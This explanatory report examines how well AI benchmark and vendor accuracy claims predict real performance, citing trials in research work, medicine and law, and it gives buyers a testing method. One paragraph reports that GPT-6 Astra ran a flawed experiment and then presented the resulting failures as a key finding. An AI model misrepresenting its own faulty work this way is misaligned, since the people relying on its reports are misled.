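Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between benchmark scores and performance in a real job by giving models tasks from its own work. In a round it published in October 2026, six models each got 11 tasks from five kinds of work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had about the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt per task and no human help. The score was the share of requirements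 met from the list Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, that roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the common scale described earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent on the hand-graded tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra about 65 percent, a gap of 17 points. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

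I would be tempted to read a great deal into 17 points, but the test is small.

If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the lead had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95 percent interval for the true gap would run from about zero to 34 points. The standard is also one research organisation's, and another employer might care about different things.

Still, such a difference is easy to explain. An index that sums up many subjects can hide opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares the previous versions of the same two models, which were two points apart on the overall index. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable's 167. Epoch AI's tasks also require judgement about what matters in a set of results, which few benchmarks test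 because a program can't easily mark it.

Readers can also misunderstand the 65 percent that Astra's predecessor and Fable 5.1 both scored in October. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) insist in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this score means a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on response length set too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

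A model's scores can differ greatly between kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. It also has the best result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which uses real freelance projects, but human judges rated its work as at least as good as a paid professional's on only 15.8 percent of them. Repairing a known fault in a program is a much narrower job than delivering a finished project to a client, so the two results are consistent.

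### Medical and legal products under outside test

The best-known medical case is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the program's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alarm level they examined, the program raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 33 percent. Doctors would have had to look into about eight alerts to find one case.

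Part of the explanation is which scores counted as predictions. In a 2024 follow-up, also at Michigan, the program did well when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The area fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, which is when a warning is most useful. By then, Epic had released a new version that hospitals can tune on their own patients. The old figures don't apply to that version, so a hospital would need to test it separately.

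In law, Thomson Reuters said in 2024 that a Westlaw research assistant was about 90 percent accurate in the company's internal tests. Researchers at Stanford and Yale had tested this and other tools on 202 questions, after registering the questions and marking scheme, and they published the study in a journal in 2025. They marked 42 percent of the Westlaw tool's answers as accurate. Another 33 percent contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer, and the rest were incomplete. For a rival tool from LexisNexis, 65 percent of answers were accurate and 17 percent were false or wrongly sourced.

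Chance can't explain a gap between 90 and 42 percent on 202 questions, but the choice of questions might explain a good part of it. The researchers included some questions that rest on a false premise, to test whether the tools would point it out. Thomson Reuters replied that its figure reflected how customers use the product. Both sides may have measured correctly, and nobody outside the company can tell which set is more like a working lawyer's questions without seeing the company's. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three other legal products and ChatGPT all did somewhat better than lawyers on a set of research questions. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part, so the result provides little information about the two products in the earlier study.

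A product can also do well when tested alone and badly when people use it. In an experiment led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, 1,298 members of the British public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models, given the scenarios directly, named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. Some users left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow the advice they got. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without users still wouldn't measure how well people do with them.

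### Scores that did predict use

Test scores do sometimes carry over to actual use. In 2019, researchers compared a program that reads breast X-rays with 101 radiologists on 2,652 past examinations, and the program did about as well as the average radiologist. Researchers in Sweden then tested the same product in ordinary screening. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a reading in which the program marked suspicious areas and helped decide which images needed a second reader. With the program, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent fewer images to read. In results published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the group with the program (1.55 per thousand against 1.76).

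The earlier test had several strengths. It used real examinations from several countries, and its task was nearly the same as the one in the clinic. The trial also kept radiologists in charge of the decision. Even so, the hospitals measured the outcome they cared about instead of relying on the forecast alone.

In a smaller case, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. According to Hong and colleagues, the organisation has partly automated that step in its daily work. The test task and the job were practically identical, so the forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

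Benchmarks are also better at separating strong systems from weak ones than at separating close rivals. In Epoch AI's October round, the models with publicly downloadable parameters, which generally trail on benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built from professional work and expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness. They don't think a high score would mean a model can do a whole job, because the tasks are self-contained and already clearly defined. A buyer can reasonably use published scores to pick three products to try, but should be wary of using them to make the final choice.

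### What the law requires

No general US statute prescribes how companies calculate or present accuracy figures. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The prohibition also covers true numbers that give a false impression, as Workado's case shows. The penalties for a first offence are mild. Workado's order contains no fine, although each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

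States can also challenge accuracy claims. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a program for summarising patient notes and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support that rate. It denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain in future what any such figure means and how it was calculated.

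The European Union's AI Act is more specific, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes providers declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buyers who plan to rely on these articles should check the current text of the Act.

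A program that reads invoices would probably not count as high-risk in any case. Older EU rules on misleading advertising still apply to it, and they let courts demand evidence for a factual claim. But the contract protects most business buyers better than any of these laws. It can state the accuracy the vendor promises, the documents and marking rules for measuring it, and what happens if the product falls short.

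### A trial on the buyer's own cases

The buyer needs its own measurement to write such a contract and to decide whether to sign it. NIST's draft guidance, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), offers organisations a four-stage method for building a test around their own objectives. A company buying a document reader can use a simpler method.

The company should begin with a complete list of the documents it received over the past few months and let a computer pick a sample at random, because staff who choose "typical" documents by hand tend to leave out the crumpled and strange ones. The vendor should not see the sample beforehand. The company should run the documents through the product exactly as it would after purchase, with its own scanner and the standard settings, and have two people mark the readings under rules written in advance. It should decide before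 the test what accuracy it would accept.

Suppose the property company from the earlier section does this with 400 documents. Counting every missing answer as wrong, it gets these invented results:

| Document type | Sampled | Read correctly | Accuracy | In the vendor's tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoices | 163 | 157 | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Contracts | 157 | 122 | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Handwritten forms | 58 | 30 | 51.7% | 50.0% |
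| Foreign-language papers | 22 | 10 | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| **Total** | **400** | **319** | **79.8%** | **90.25%** |

The interval for the total is 75.5 to 83.4 percent, so the advertised 95.0 percent would have been a very bad forecast for this company. Reweighting the vendor's counts to the company's mix of mail gives 78.2 percent, which would have been a good forecast. The company could have learned most of this from the table before the trial, but it could not have known that the vendor's documents would resemble its own, as they did in this case.

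The trial so far measures only the assistant. Clerks who see a long run of correct readings may stop checking carefully, and the trial can't detect that. To measure the finished work, the company can randomly assign half of the incoming documents to clerks who use the assistant and half to clerks who don't, as the Swedish hospitals did with their X-rays. It should then compare the remaining errors and the time spent.

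After the purchase, the company should keep marking a random sample, including documents nobody has complained about. If it marks 200 a month and accuracy is normally 80 percent, it could investigate whenever 148 or fewer are right. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in four years. If the true accuracy fell to 70 percent, the company would notice within the first month about nine times in ten. A fall to 77 percent would trigger an investigation in fewer than one month in five, so someone should also look at the total over a longer period.

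A fall in accuracy may not come from the assistant. The company may have taken on tenants who write their forms by hand, or bought a worse scanner. Results by document type will usually separate these causes. When they don't, it helps to have kept a few hundred marked documents from the original trial. If the assistant still reads those as well as it did before, the incoming mail has probably changed. If it reads them worse, the vendor should explain why.
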